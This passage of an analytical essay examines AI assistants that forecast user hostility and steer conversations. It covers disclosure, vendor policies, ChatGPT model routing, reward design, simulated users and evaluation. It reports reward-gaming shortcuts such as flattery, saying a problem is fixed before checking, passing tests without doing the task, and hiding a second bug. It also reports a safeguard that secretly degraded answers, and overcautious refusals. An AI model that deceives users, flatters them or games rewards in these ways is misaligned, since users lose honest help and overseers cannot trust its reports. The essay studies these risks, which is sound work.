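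Users may also object that they didn't ask to be assessed, for example when they only wanted sales added up by month. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* reflects a version of this concern. It bars customers from using Claude to infer people's emotions, except for medical or safety reasons, or to rate people's trustworthiness or social behaviour without their knowledge or consent. It is unclear whether these rules would stop a shop from running a hostility forecaster on its shoppers, because the same section exempts content moderation. The rules also apply only to what customers do with Claude, so they don't limit how Claude itself reads the person it is talking to.

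Hidden steering is a further problem because people can't refuse what they don't know about. A user can say no if the assistant suggests a break, but if it gives a vaguer answer because it predicts hostility, without saying why, they can't turn that down or point out that the prediction was wrong.

### Would the step survive an explanation?

One way to catch bad hidden steps is to ask whether the assistant could explain them to the user without embarrassment. "I reread your first message because three fixes had failed" passes, and so does "I kept it short because you seemed to be in a hurry". "I didn't mention the second bug because I thought you would shout at me" fails, because the user needed to know about the bug.

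Claude's constitution, which sets out the character and values Anthropic wants the model to have, includes a similar test. In the version published in January 2026, the passage on manipulation treats it as a warning sign if Claude is influencing someone "in a way it wouldn't be comfortable disclosing".

A forecast of hostility is awkward to disclose, even when the step the assistant takes in response is harmless. Few people would mind a shorter reply, but many would mind hearing "I kept it short because I thought you were about to become abusive". The assistant would be accusing a civil person of something they haven't done. Snyder and Swann's noise experiment suggests that labeling someone hostile could even help make them hostile.

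The assistant could say that it reread the instructions because three fixes had failed, without mentioning the user. That is honest if it would have done the same with any user. If it rereads them only when the forecast of hostility is high, that explanation hides the real reason. The developer can avoid this problem by making failed fixes, rather than the forecast, trigger the check. The assistant can then give the real reason, and it doesn't need to forecast hostility.

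For steps that depend on a forecast, the company could tell all users in advance that the assistant adjusts its replies when a conversation seems tense, let them turn this off, and have the assistant answer truthfully if they ask about it. A general notice doesn't accuse anyone in particular, but few people read such notices, so it is weak evidence of consent.

Users can also learn from disclosure that angry messages get more careful answers. Some will then write angry messages, and polite users will get worse service. This is a good reason to give everyone the more careful answer.

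Companies sometimes argue that a measure works only if it stays hidden. Willison (2026) recounts that Anthropic made this argument in June 2026. A safeguard in its model Claude Fable 5 detected requests related to developing frontier language models and made the answers less effective without telling the user. Anthropic disclosed this in the technical document released with the model, but not in the conversations. After an outcry, the company apologised and said flagged requests would now visibly go to another model, Opus 4.8.

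Anthropic kept the safeguard secret because people can probe a visible one for weaknesses, which means it takes longer to make robust. A hidden one could be narrower, and Anthropic said this allowed it to release the model quickly with very few false positives. That may be true, but the company concluded that it had made "the wrong tradeoff". The argument for secrecy is much weaker when the aim is to prevent hostility, since hardly anyone has a reason to outwit a system that tries to keep them calm. Anthropic's safeguard wasn't paternalistic, because it wasn't there for the users' benefit, but users still objected to being steered in secret.

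### What Anthropic and OpenAI allow

Claude's constitution mostly discourages acting on suspicion. It says Claude should respect people's right to make decisions "within their own life and purview". It lists "lecturing or moralizing when no one asked" and "assuming bad intent on thin evidence" among the faults of an over-cautious assistant. An assistant that reminded a user to stay respectful when the user had only complained would commit both faults.

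The constitution also says that Claude may openly set boundaries "in cases of insult, malice, or sustained abuse", which are all things a user has already done. It allows boundaries in situations Claude finds distressing too, a vaguer condition that could apply before anyone has insulted Claude. But because Claude must set these boundaries openly, the user would at least know about them and could object.

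The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company's models should behave, similarly tell a model to assume best intentions and never to steer a user "in pursuit of an agenda of its own". The first instruction is hard to reconcile with treating a civil user as a future abuser. The second restricts early steering less, because calming a user down so that they get a working script serves the user's agenda, but it would rule out calming them to protect the company's ratings.

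Anthropic went further than these general principles in August 2025, when it gave Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 the ability to end persistently abusive conversations as a last resort. Users can then start a new chat or edit an earlier message and try again, according to *Anthropic's Claude can now end 'persistently harmful or abusive' conversations* (2025), so they lose little more than the thread.

The rule for ending abusive conversations is based on the user's conduct, but it has an exception that depends on a prediction. Claude must not end a conversation if the user might be at imminent risk of harming themselves or someone else. This prediction protects the user from losing the assistant's help. If it is wrong, the only harm is that an abusive conversation goes on longer, so Anthropic can make the exception on weak evidence.

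Anthropic added a rule for users in October 2026, and since 12 November its usage policy has barred "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior toward our models". The rule applies only to extreme cases in which someone is repeatedly cruel for no discernible purpose. CBS News' *Anthropic bars "abusive or cruel" behavior toward its Claude AI model* quotes the company as saying that it doesn't cover ordinary frustration or pushback. Dark fiction and research on models are also exempt. The user with the broken script wouldn't break the rule by calling the assistant a useless piece of garbage.

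This is another rule about conduct, because cruelty can't be known to be sustained until it has gone on for some time. Anthropic says that Claude's ability to end conversations will remain the main way to enforce it, but the usage policy as a whole also allows the company to warn, limit, suspend or cut off anyone it suspects of breaking the policy. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Usage Policy Ban on 'Abusive or Cruel Behavior' Toward Claude AI* (2026) notes that the policy doesn't specify how the company will judge borderline cases.

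### Whom does the cruelty rule protect?

Anthropic presented the 2025 feature as a precaution for the model's sake. In the company's pre-release tests, Claude Opus 4 had shown apparent distress when users sought harmful content, and had tended to end such conversations when it could. Anthropic remained highly uncertain whether Claude can be harmed, but considered the feature an easy way to reduce the risk. The 2026 policy doesn't explicitly mention the model's welfare, according to AFP's report *Anthropic bans 'cruel' behaviour against its Claude AI* (The Express Tribune, 2026).

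SmarterArticles' *Anthropic Bans Cruelty to Claude* (2026) names three possible beneficiaries of the ban: the model, the person being cruel, and everyone else, including future models that learn from records of how people treated earlier ones. Whether the ban is paternalistic depends on which of them it is for, even though its wording is the same in each case.

The second possibility comes from Immanuel Kant's argument about animals, which *Anthropic’s Claude cruelty policy risks humanising AI* (Harkness, 2026) applies to chatbots. Kant thought that people owe duties only to human beings, but that cruelty to animals dulls compassion and so makes people treat each other worse. If the rule exists to protect the user's own character, it is hard paternalism, because a person can be cruel to a chatbot deliberately. The rule isn't paternalistic if it exists to protect people the user will meet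 later, but justifying it then requires evidence that cruelty to chatbots spreads to people.

One critic of the rule, Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, says that AI systems don't feel or suffer, and that granting them moral protection would be "a recipe for disaster" because it would make more capable systems harder to control. *Anthropic Bans Cruelty to Claude, Still Won't Say What It Protects* (Goa, 2026) explains that he also considers Anthropic's reasoning circular, because the company trains Claude on a document that describes its moral status as uncertain, and the model then behaves as if its status were uncertain. This is a fair objection to using Claude's statements about itself as evidence, but it doesn't show that the model can't be harmed.

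Prada (2026) complains in *Anthropic Is Banning ‘Cruel’ Treatment of Claude. Yes, the Chatbot* that technology companies protect a chatbot from insults while people face harassment and death threats on their platforms. Anthropic doesn't run a social network, so the complaint applies more to the industry than to Anthropic. CubicleZombie (2026) reports in *Anthropic Bans Cruelty Toward Claude* that others worry the ban on cruelty encourages unhealthy attachment to software and limits what people may do with a product they have paid for.

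The objection about paying customers would be serious if Claude often ended conversations by mistake. Anthropic says the vast majority of users will never have a conversation ended, but Goa points out that the company has published no figures on how often it happens. Without them, outsiders can't tell how many ordinary frustrated users lose a conversation. They would also need to know how many such users are affected by any step based on a forecast.

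### When ChatGPT switched models

OpenAI has already tried steering people based on what a system infers about them. In September 2025, it announced that ChatGPT would send some sensitive conversations, such as those showing signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model, regardless of which model the user had selected. Reasoning models work through a problem before they answer, and OpenAI had found that they followed its safety guidelines more consistently. A week earlier, the parents of a 16-year-old who had died by suicide had sued the company over his conversations with ChatGPT.

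The change became controversial later that month, when subscribers noticed that a different model was answering messages they had sent to GPT-4o, an older model that many of them found warmer. Nick Turley, then the head of ChatGPT, explained that OpenAI was testing a system that could switch models when a conversation touched on sensitive or emotional topics. The system decided separately for each message, and ChatGPT would tell users which model was active if they asked.

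Users objected that they had paid for a particular model, that OpenAI switched them to another without telling them, and that harmless emotional remarks could trigger the switch. Many felt that OpenAI was treating them as patients or children.

All of Dworkin's conditions seem to apply, at least if the motive was the users' welfare. The system overrode a choice they had made, without asking them, for their own good. OpenAI was also facing a lawsuit, so it may have acted partly to protect itself. The switch is easier to defend because it was temporary and because someone in acute distress may not be choosing freely. Feinberg's soft paternalism allows a brief intervention in such a case, especially when the possible harm is death.

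That defence doesn't cover the people the system misjudged, and there were probably many. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of users active in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Suppose a detector catches 90% of these users and wrongly flags 1% of the others. Out of 100,000 users, it would flag 135 correctly and about 1,000 by mistake. When a condition is this rare, the step the system takes has to be acceptable to people who didn't need it.

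A notice such as "This reply comes from a model that takes more care with difficult subjects" might have made the switch more acceptable, because people would have known what had happened without being diagnosed. Some would still have disliked the switch, but they could have rephrased the message or complained. Anthropic chose this kind of visible switch when it changed Fable 5's safeguard the following year.

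OpenAI kept the system but changed it. In early October, it updated GPT-5 Instant, a faster model, to respond better to people in distress and began sending the sensitive parts of conversations to it. Later that month, its chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged that the company's caution about mental health had made ChatGPT less useful and enjoyable for many people without such problems, and promised to relax the restrictions. In February 2026, OpenAI removed GPT-4o, which many of the objectors had wanted to keep, from ChatGPT.

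Predicted hostility is a weaker reason to override someone's choice of model. The system was meant to prevent deaths, whereas steering a conversation away from a predicted insult is usually meant to prevent an unpleasant exchange with software. An assistant can offer to hand an annoyed user over to a model that is better at fixing scripts, and most users would probably accept.

### Do assistants respect people's choices?

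A model may not follow its written principles. In *HumanAgencyBench*, Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) tested how well 25 models support human agency, defined as a person's capacity to shape their future deliberately. They had GPT-4.1 write thousands of imaginary user messages and kept 500 to test each of six behaviours. Another model, o3, scored each reply out of ten, deducting points for each fault on a list.

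The test closest to steering is for what the researchers call value manipulation. The imaginary user has an unusual priority, such as a strong liking for palindromes, and must choose between that and something conventional, such as more money. Models score well for helping the user follow their stated priority rather than pushing them towards the conventional option. The average score was 42.1%. Anthropic's models had the highest overall scores across the six behaviours but the lowest on this one, at 25.1%, while Meta's averaged 56.2%.

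If a model doesn't accept that someone prefers palindromes to money, it may also have trouble accepting that someone would rather send a harsh email than a profitable one. But the preferences in the test are deliberately odd, so it may be reasonable to doubt that the user means them, while an angry tenant's priorities are much easier to understand.

The order changed when the imaginary user asked the model to make an important decision for them, such as whether to quit a job. In these tests, a model scores well by leaving the decision to the user. Anthropic's models averaged 59.5%, OpenAI's 26.1% and xAI's 17.8%. But the user has explicitly asked the model to decide and given reasons, such as stress, so refusing for the user's own good looks rather paternalistic itself. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that any definition of agency will clash with some people's intuitions, and advise developers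 not to treat the scores as a target.

Most models also rarely asked a clarifying question when a request lacked crucial information. The average score was 24.2%, although the four newest models and one older Claude model scored between 62% and 81%. This matters for early steering because a question is often the least presumptuous step. An assistant that asks what the email should achieve doesn't have to guess whether the user wants the deposit back or wants the landlord to know how they feel.

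The scores cover models up to GPT-5 and Claude 4.1 Opus, which newer models have since overtaken. Each test is a single message, so the tests don't measure whether a model becomes more controlling as a user grows annoyed. When 468 people rated some of the same replies, o3's scores agreed moderately with the average human rating, and the raters agreed with each other less than that.

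## How could an assistant be trained to steer well?

Written principles don't guarantee good conduct, as the uneven *HumanAgencyBench* scores show, so a developer who wants an assistant to steer well has to build in that ability. The developer can either run a separate forecaster that signals the assistant when the risk of hostility is high, or train the assistant to behave well in tense conversations without an explicit forecast.

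### A separate forecaster or a trained habit

A separate forecaster records a score after each message, so the developer can look it up and see whether it led the assistant to act. The developer can also compare false alarms between groups of users, raise the threshold for acting, or switch the signal off for a random share of conversations.

The signal doesn't show what is causing the tension, though, and an assistant given only that number may become guarded. A note such as "three fixes have failed, and the first message mentions the date format" would be more useful. The forecaster may also need retraining whenever the assistant changes.

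An assistant trained to steer works from the whole conversation, so it can detect a complaint and look for its cause at the same time. But it produces no score to inspect, so when a reply is short, nobody can tell whether that is because the question was simple or because the model predicted hostility. The developer also has to keep a second version of the model to see how conversations go without steering.

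If a model writes out its reasoning before each reply, a developer can read it for signs that the model expects abuse. The reasoning may be incomplete, however. Luo and colleagues found that some voice models carried traces of a speaker's tone internally but failed to report it. Models that reason first may also give better emotional support. In *RLVER*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025) trained two versions of a small model to comfort people. The version that reasoned before replying scored 79.2 out of 100 on a test of emotional support, compared with 61.7 for the version that didn't.

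### Rules in the prompt

The easiest way to shape an assistant's conduct is to give it instructions, which requires no training. Sun, Xu and Li (2026), in *Reducing Conversational Escalation in Large Language Model Dialogue with Nonviolent Communication Constraints*, based their instructions on nonviolent communication, a method of resolving conflict by describing events without judging them and attending to people's feelings and needs. Under their rules, the assistant should acknowledge the user's feelings without endorsing blame, avoid guessing at other people's motives, and ask questions before giving advice when important details are missing.

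They tested the rules on 500 invented situations in which a user complains about someone else, such as a colleague, partner or neighbour. Language models played both the user and the assistant for five turns. Each of three small assistants ran once with the rules and once with a standard prompt. Another model, DeepSeek-V3, then rated the change in the user's hostility on a scale from −2 to +2. The table shows how often the conflict escalated with the most stubborn of three simulated users.

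| Assistant | Standard prompt | Nonviolent communication rules |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64.4% | 56.4% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 70.0% | 62.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 83.8% | 76.4% |

The reductions were slightly larger, at 9 to 12 percentage points, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as a second judge. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, the reductions for the two easier users were 1 to 6 points.

The choice of simulated user made a much bigger difference than the rules did. Sun and colleagues used three different models to simulate users, without instructing any of them to be stubborn, and found that the users simulated by larger models stayed angry longer. With the standard prompt, 5.4% of the Llama assistant's conversations escalated with one simulated user and 64.4% with another, and nobody knows which of the three is closest to a real person.

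The judges also looked only at the user's mood, and even that is hard to score. In one example, a manager is furious with an employee who missed a deadline. The conversation scored −1 with the standard prompt and +2 with the rules. Yet in both abridged transcripts, the manager ends up planning a calm talk and worrying that the employee won't take it seriously.

The rules would suit the email to the landlord better than the broken script, since every simulated user was angry at someone other than the assistant. But the rule against framing people as right or wrong could do harm even with the email, because a tenant whose landlord has no right to keep the deposit needs to know that.

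### Rewarding a whole conversation

Reinforcement learning changes the model itself, by letting it try different replies and making the successful ones more likely. A reply that looks good on its own may cause trouble three messages later, so the reward should depend on how the whole conversation goes. Training usually works like this:

1. A language model plays a user with a personality, a problem and a starting mood.
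2. The assistant holds several conversations with this user, all from the same starting point.
3. Each conversation receives a reward at the end.
4. The training program makes the replies in the better conversations more likely and those in the worse ones less likely.

In RLVER, a simulated user updates a mood score from 0 to 100 after every reply, and the final score is the assistant's only reward. Training on 500 scenarios raised a 7-billion-parameter model's average score from 13.3 to 79.2. The share of conversations that ended with a score below 10 fell from 76% to 9%. However, one model simulated the user in both training and testing, so the assistant may partly have learned what raises that particular model's scores.

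A single reward at the end doesn't show which replies helped. If the assistant annoys the user with its second reply and fixes the problem with its fifth, both get the same credit. Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *EIBench*, solve this by also using the changes in the simulated user's state along the way. They track how upset the user is and how willing the user is to engage, both from 0 to 100. The effect of a reply is the average of the fall in the first number and the rise in the second, divided by 100. The credit for each reply is then

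credit = relative success of the conversation + 15 × (effect of this reply − average effect in this conversation)

The first term compares the conversation's final reward with those of the other conversations from the same starting point. If this term is +1 and the conversation has three replies, the credits might work out as follows. The first reply makes the user 10 points more upset, the second 30 points less upset and the third 10 points less upset, while willingness to engage stays the same. The effects are −0.05, +0.15 and +0.05, and their average is +0.05. The replies therefore get credits of −0.5, +2.5 and +1. Because the first reply's credit is negative, training discourages it even though the conversation went well.

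This raised an 8-billion-parameter model's score from −22.4 to +22.4, on a scale where 0 means the user ended up no better or worse than at the start and 100 means a realistic good outcome. Training with only the final reward raised it to −4.9. Training without subtracting the average raised it only to +10.0, because every reply in an improving conversation then got extra credit.

One group of scenarios resembles the broken script because the assistant has made a mistake and has to win back the user's trust. The model's score on this group rose from −35.9 to +15.6. When a user pressed it to give up a reasonable limit, it reached only +0.2. All 15 untrained models in the comparison, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored below zero on these scenarios. Some refused rigidly, while others wrote long, polite replies that didn't address the user's concern.

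Similar methods exist for other kinds of conversation. *MICA* (2026) assigns credit across the turns of long emotional-support conversations. *ProMediConv* (2026) trains a mediator for legal disputes, which are closer to the quarrel in the group chat. Language models play the two sides, a small model chooses the mediator's next strategy, and the reward depends on the mediation's progress. Rewarding progress is better than rewarding calm alone, since two people can be calm and still disagree, but a settlement can also be unfair to one of them.

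Training with a harder simulated user doesn't necessarily produce a better assistant. When Wang and colleagues trained against a stricter, more reserved user, their model scored 66.4 instead of 79.2. It also did worse when tested on strict users, probably because it had so few successes to learn from. Wei, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Loop Self-Evolution via Verifiable Emotion Feedback for Multi-Turn Empathetic Dialogue*, therefore gave their assistant more practice in situations where it succeeded about half the time. This raised the average final mood from 72.0 to 79.2 with the same total amount of practice. They kept the simulated user fixed, because if it changed during training, a better score could mean either a better assistant or a more easily pleased user.

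### What each reward teaches

During RLVER training, the model used increasing amounts of praise and empathy, while advice remained rare. Wang and colleagues welcome this and describe advice as a low-effort shortcut. Favoring empathy over advice may be right for someone who is grieving, but after a third failed fix, an assistant with the same habit might offer sympathy without correcting the fix.

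Rewarding a better mood can also teach the assistant to take the user's side too readily. Wei and colleagues describe a simulated illustrator whose partner had belittled her work. An assistant trained with the RLVER method agreed that he had ignored her by choice and called him "a waste of you", and her mood fell from 40 to 10. The assistant trained with their method talked about what the work meant to her, and her mood rose to 98. They chose this example to showcase their method, but it shows that agreement can inflame a conflict. *Position* (2026), which argues for optimising models for users' well-being, warns that rewarding affirmation teaches models to confuse emotional support with endorsement. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) cites evidence that training on people's preferences can strengthen some kinds of flattery and agreement.

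The table lists some possible rewards and the easiest way for an assistant to earn each without steering well.

| Reward | Shortcut |
|---|---|
| The user is calm at the end | Flatter the user, or give in to every demand |
| The conversation contains no insults | Give vague answers, or make the user leave early |
| The forecaster's estimate of the risk falls | Use wording that lowers the score, whatever the user thinks of it |
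| The user gives a good rating straight away | Say that the problem is solved before anyone has checked |
| An automatic test says that the problem is solved | Pass the test without doing what the user wanted |
| The test passes and the user is still satisfied later | Steer users towards easier tasks |

Collecting ratings immediately can reward a chatbot for raising false hopes. This is especially risky for the broken script, because "it's fixed" sounds best before the user runs it. *RLHS* (2025) proposes collecting feedback after a real or simulated user has seen the result of following the assistant's advice. For example, someone who buys a product that a chatbot recommended would give a rating after finding out whether the product meets their needs.

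Automatic tests of success are also imperfect, because their results often differ from users' judgments. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared how users and a program that checked the final database judged conversations with a customer-service assistant. Of the conversations that failed the program's check, users considered 70.6% successful. Of those that passed, they considered 33% unsuccessful or only partly successful.

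Requiring both a solved problem and the user's later approval makes most of the shortcuts less rewarding. Flattery won't produce a script that totals sales by month, and a script that passes a test but gives the wrong totals will disappoint the user the next day. But users who gave up may never send a later rating, and if the developer leaves them out of the data, driving dissatisfied people away raises the average rating.

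It is hard to design a penalty for bad behaviour. *AI Empathy Erodes Cognitive Autonomy in Younger Users* (2026) proposes deducting points when the emotional tone of a reply is too similar to the user's. This would discourage an assistant from becoming indignant along with an angry tenant, but it would miss a cheerful "You're absolutely right!", because that reply's tone is very different from the tenant's.

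### Learning when not to act

Rewarding an assistant when conversations end well doesn't teach it when to hold back. If it suggests a pause and the user calms down, the suggestion gets the credit even if the user would have calmed down anyway. The training data therefore has to include what happens when the assistant replies as usual.

An assistant could be trained on pairs of conversations that contain the same tense message, where one conversation in each pair recovers without any steering. Suppose two users write "did you even read what I sent?" after identical conversations about a broken script. One will calm down as soon as the script runs, while the other is close to shouting. The assistant can't tell them apart, but it can learn which reply works for both. Finding the mistake helps both users, whereas a remark about their tone is likely to offend the one who was never going to be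 hostile.

Real logs contain few exact pairs, but a developer can create them by stopping a simulated conversation at the tense message and continuing it many times, with and without the extra step. Kim and colleagues' deferral system simulates the next message during a live conversation, whereas here the simulation happens during training, so the finished assistant doesn't need to do it. *All Learning Has an Emotional Basis, So Does Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2025) uses a related idea for task-focused dialogue systems. It rewards a reply for how much better the simulated user feels than after alternative replies at the same point, so a reply gets no extra reward if the user calms down equally well after all of them.

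The developer can also subtract a penalty from the assistant's reward for each visible intervention. Suppose 80 of 100 tense conversations recover after an ordinary reply, and naming the tension raises this to 85. If each recovery earns one point, naming the tension adds an average of 0.05 points per conversation, so with a penalty of 0.1 the assistant learns not to do it. If only 40 recover after an ordinary reply and 60 after naming the tension, the gain is 0.2, and the assistant learns to name it. The penalty plays the same role as a step's drawbacks in the decision rule.

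For this to work, the practice conversations must recover about as often as real ones do. An assistant that practises mostly on conversations that derail will learn to intervene too often, for the same reason that a forecaster trained on balanced data overestimates the risk.

Penalizing visible steps could also teach the assistant to steer in ways that are harder to notice. Instead of naming the tension, it might become vague or fail to mention a second bug in the script. The developer should therefore compare each reply with the assistant's reply to the same request in a neutral tone, and deduct points if useful information is missing. The developer should never penalize the assistant for fixing the script.

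The choice of raters matters too. The people who rated replies for Wei and colleagues and Zhu and colleagues judged prepared scenarios and were not experiencing the frustration themselves. An observer may admire a patient, sympathetic reply that would infuriate the person waiting for a fix. With consent, a developer could instead contact angry users a day later, show them two possible replies to their own message, and ask which they would have preferred.

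Some of these users would choose the reply that gave in to them, so the developer would still need to check whether the problem was solved. The ratings should also include blunt users who never became hostile, since the assistant's false alarms are about them.

### Simulated users who calm down too easily

This kind of training works only if simulated users react roughly as people do, and many are too easy to deal with. Zhou and colleagues gave 451 people and 31 simulators the same 165 customer-service tasks with the same assistant. When GPT-4o played the customer, about 49% of its messages contained polite language, compared with 15% of people's messages. Only 1% of its messages were short, compared with 29% of people's. Simulators were also less accusatory. The assistant completed 63.6% of the tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulators. An assistant trained on such simulators could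 learn that an apology is usually enough to calm a customer. The people in the study were also acting out a task, so customers with their own money at stake may be angrier still.

A simulator can also be too argumentative, or argue about the wrong things. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) used real ChatGPT conversations in which the assistant either challenged or endorsed something the user believed. Among users who replied, 20.5% pushed back after a challenge and 8.2% after an endorsement. A GPT-based simulator pushed back 27.1% of the time in both cases. It reacted mainly to whether the assistant was factually right, and sometimes corrected the opinion of the user it was playing. Two Claude simulators responded to disagreement more like people do, but they pushed back far too often, after up to half of the challenges.

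Huang also found that real users were more likely to leave after a challenge, whereas simulated users rarely left. A real user who dislikes being told to stay respectful may do the same. An assistant trained with simulated users who always stay gets another chance after such a remark, so it may never learn that the remark can drive people away.

Simply telling a simulator to be angry causes a different problem. Tennenholtz, Meshi and colleagues (2026), in *Controllable User Simulation*, point out that developers often label recorded users by how their conversations ended, such as "ends up frustrated", and train a simulator on those labels. If those users were frustrated because the old assistant was bad, the simulator becomes frustrated even when a new assistant does everything right.

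In one example, a shop assistant can recommend two products, one that satisfies 80% of customers and one that satisfies 20%. The old assistant recommended each half the time, so half of its customers bought something. A new assistant that always recommends the better product should succeed 80% of the time, but a simulator trained on the outcome labels still gives it a 50% success rate. An assistant trained with that simulator would get no reward for improving. Tennenholtz and colleagues recommend setting only the simulated user's starting mood and patience, and letting the anger rise or fall in response to what the assistant does.

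Training the simulated user can make it more realistic. *MIMESIS* (2026) rewards the simulated user for showing a particular behaviour naturally and at the right moment. It halves the reward if the simulated user only describes the behaviour, for instance by saying that it is impatient.

Hasan, Charu and colleagues (2026) used recordings of real conflict in *DeEscalWild*. They started with about 5,000 online videos of the police and kept 1,500 encounters, averaging 18 minutes each. They trained five small models to play the civilian so that officers could practise de-escalation on them. The study doesn't train a model to calm anyone down.

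Before training, the simulated civilians were much too polite. When an officer ordered one out of a car, it replied, "I am afraid I cannot comply with that request." After training, it refused in angry slang and demanded to know why the officer had stopped it. Two language models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, rated the civilians' realism from 0 to 100. The best of the five trained models, Qwen 2.5 with 3 billion parameters, rose from 35.4 to 62.1 in Gemini 3.1 Pro's ratings and from 34.8 to 60.8 in GPT-5.4's. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a much larger model given only a few examples, scored 55.4 and 54.1.

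A police de-escalation instructor and a crisis intervention expert also rated the trained Qwen model highest, at 4.28 out of 5 across 12 scenarios. But Hasan and colleagues didn't test whether practising with it improves officers' decisions. A person facing arrest also behaves very differently from someone with a broken script, so the main lesson for assistants is that recordings of real anger can make simulated anger more convincing.

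Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, tested whether training with more realistic simulated users improves an assistant. They trained copies of the same assistant with different simulated users and had 283 people compare the results. Training with a model that was only told to act like a user made no measurable difference, with people preferring the trained assistant to the original 50.6% of the time. When the simulator had learned from real users' messages, they preferred the trained assistant 58.1% of the time. Using a larger model as the simulator helped only if it had learned from real messages.

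Training a simulator on real messages doesn't guarantee that it will be good for every purpose. UserLM-8B, which was trained in a similar way, scored only 62.0 on Zhou and colleagues' 100-point index of similarity to real customers, compared with 76.0 for the best simulator and 92.7 for people compared with each other. Zhou and colleagues suspect that small specialised models like UserLM-8B have trouble following detailed role-play instructions. Combining simulators may help. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) found a large gap between 24 simulators and real users in coding and writing tasks, and narrowed it by combining simulators with complementary behaviour.

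A more realistic simulated user may not help much with the broken script, though. In an automated test by Suh and colleagues, the assistant trained with the realistic simulator did better at creative writing and editing than the one trained with the role-playing model, but not significantly better at coding and debugging. Coding and debugging depend mostly on finding the right answer, so training an assistant to fix bugs may prevent more anger than having it practice with angry users.

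## How could anyone check that the steering does more good than harm?

A developer can measure the risk before any steering starts, then compare large groups of conversations with and without steering. A single conversation can't show whether steering helped. If a user complains about a third failed fix, the assistant softens its reply, and the conversation stays civil, the softer reply may have prevented an insult, or the user may have been about to calm down anyway. Nobody can rerun the conversation to find out. The forecaster's accuracy after launch can't settle the question either, because steering changes the outcomes that the forecaster tries to predict.

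### Running the forecaster silently

Before the assistant acts on any forecast, the developer can run the forecaster on ordinary conversations and record its estimates without changing the replies. Comparing those estimates with how the conversations ended shows whether the forecaster is well calibrated.

Suppose the developer stores the forecast made after the user's second message in 10,000 conversations. These numbers are invented:

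| Forecast | Conversations | Hostile, if the forecasts were right | Hostile, in fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,000 | 90 | 45 (0.5%) |
| 10% | 900 | 90 | 36 (4%) |
| 50% | 100 | 50 | 20 (20%) |

This forecaster ranks conversations in the right order, but its estimates are at least twice the real risk. In the earlier example, softening the tone was worthwhile when the risk was above 6.5%, and naming the tension was worthwhile when it was above 40%. When the forecast is 10%, the real risk is 4%, so the assistant should carry on as usual. When the forecast is 50%, the real risk is 20%, so it should only soften its tone. If the assistant took the forecasts at face value, it would soften its tone at 10% and name the tension at 50%.

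With 100 conversations in the last row, the true risk could plausibly be anywhere from 13% to 29%. Narrowing that to within four points either way would take about 400 conversations in that row, which means about 40,000 in all.

The developer has to choose in advance which forecast to use from each conversation. Using the highest one makes a good forecaster look inaccurate. Suppose 100 conversations are each correctly given a 20% chance of turning hostile. After the next message, the forecast rises to 50% in 40 of them, of which 20 turn hostile, and falls to zero in the other 60, which all stay civil. Every forecast was correct when made, but if the developer groups the conversations by their highest forecast, the 20% group will contain 60 conversations, none of which turned hostile.

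A forecast can be checked only against how the conversation ended. Tran and colleagues point out that judging whether a conversation is heading for trouble at a given moment is too subjective to give reliable labels. Even endings need careful reading, since a word list also flags plenty of harmless swearing. The people who label the endings shouldn't see the forecasts, which could sway them. They should also read a random sample of the conversations that the forecaster rated safe, or nobody will notice the attacks it missed.

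### Withholding a step at random

Silent running measures the risk when the assistant behaves as usual, so it can't show how many hostile conversations a step would prevent or provoke. To measure that, the developer needs a randomised hold-out. Each time the forecast crosses the threshold, a program decides at random whether the assistant takes the step or replies as usual. Up to that moment the two groups differ only by chance, so if they later differ by more than chance would explain, the step caused the difference.

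The comparison is valid only if the developer counts every conversation in its original group, including those the user abandoned. If the assistant remembers people between conversations, the program should assign users to groups instead of single conversations, because a lecture on Monday could still annoy someone on Tuesday. It also makes sense to test one step at a time, because the Swiss checklist trial left it unclear what had helped.

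The number of conversations needed in each group is roughly

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of conversations that turn hostile without and with the step. The 7.85 comes from the conventional choices of an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (80% power) and a 5% chance of seeing a difference when there is none (5% significance). For a fall from 1.0% to 0.8%, the formula gives about 35,000 conversations per group, and a standard correction for comparing whole-number counts raises this to about 36,000.

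A rate of 1% is realistic for a forecaster that triggers too easily. A rough reading of Zeng and colleagues' data suggests that 0.4% of all conversations turn hostile. Suppose that is right and the forecaster makes errors as often as Gemma 2 did on Reddit. It would then trigger in about a third of conversations, and about 0.9% of those would turn hostile. Filling two groups with 36,000 triggered conversations each would take about 210,000 conversations in total. A popular assistant has that many within a day, but a shop whose chatbot handles 1,000 a day would need about seven months.

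The test needs far fewer conversations if the forecaster is more selective. If 20% of the conversations it flags would normally turn hostile and the step reduces this to 16%, about 1,500 conversations in each group are enough to detect the difference.

The result is a net effect, which can hide harm. A step that calms 50 people and provokes 40 looks like a small success. Comparing different levels of risk helps to separate the two effects, because in conversations that were almost certain to stay civil, any extra hostility must come from the step. Suppose naming the tension raises hostility from 5% to 12.5% in low-risk conversations and lowers it from 60% to 40% in high-risk ones. If *r* (the share of hostile conversations prevented) and *b* (the share of civil ones provoked) are the same at both levels, then

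0.05(1 − r) + 0.95b = 0.125

0.60(1 − r) + 0.40b = 0.40

The solution is *r* = 0.4 and *b* = 0.1, the same values that were made up for the earlier example. A developer could therefore use a hold-out to estimate the numbers needed to decide how sure the assistant must be before taking the step. But the developer has to try the step on some low-risk users, who are the most likely to resent it.

### Is withholding fair?

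Leaving some users without the new step isn't clearly unfair while nobody knows whether naming the tension helps. Those users lose no known benefit and get the assistant that everyone had before. The users who get the new step take the greater risk. Twitter also left some users without prompts when it tested them.

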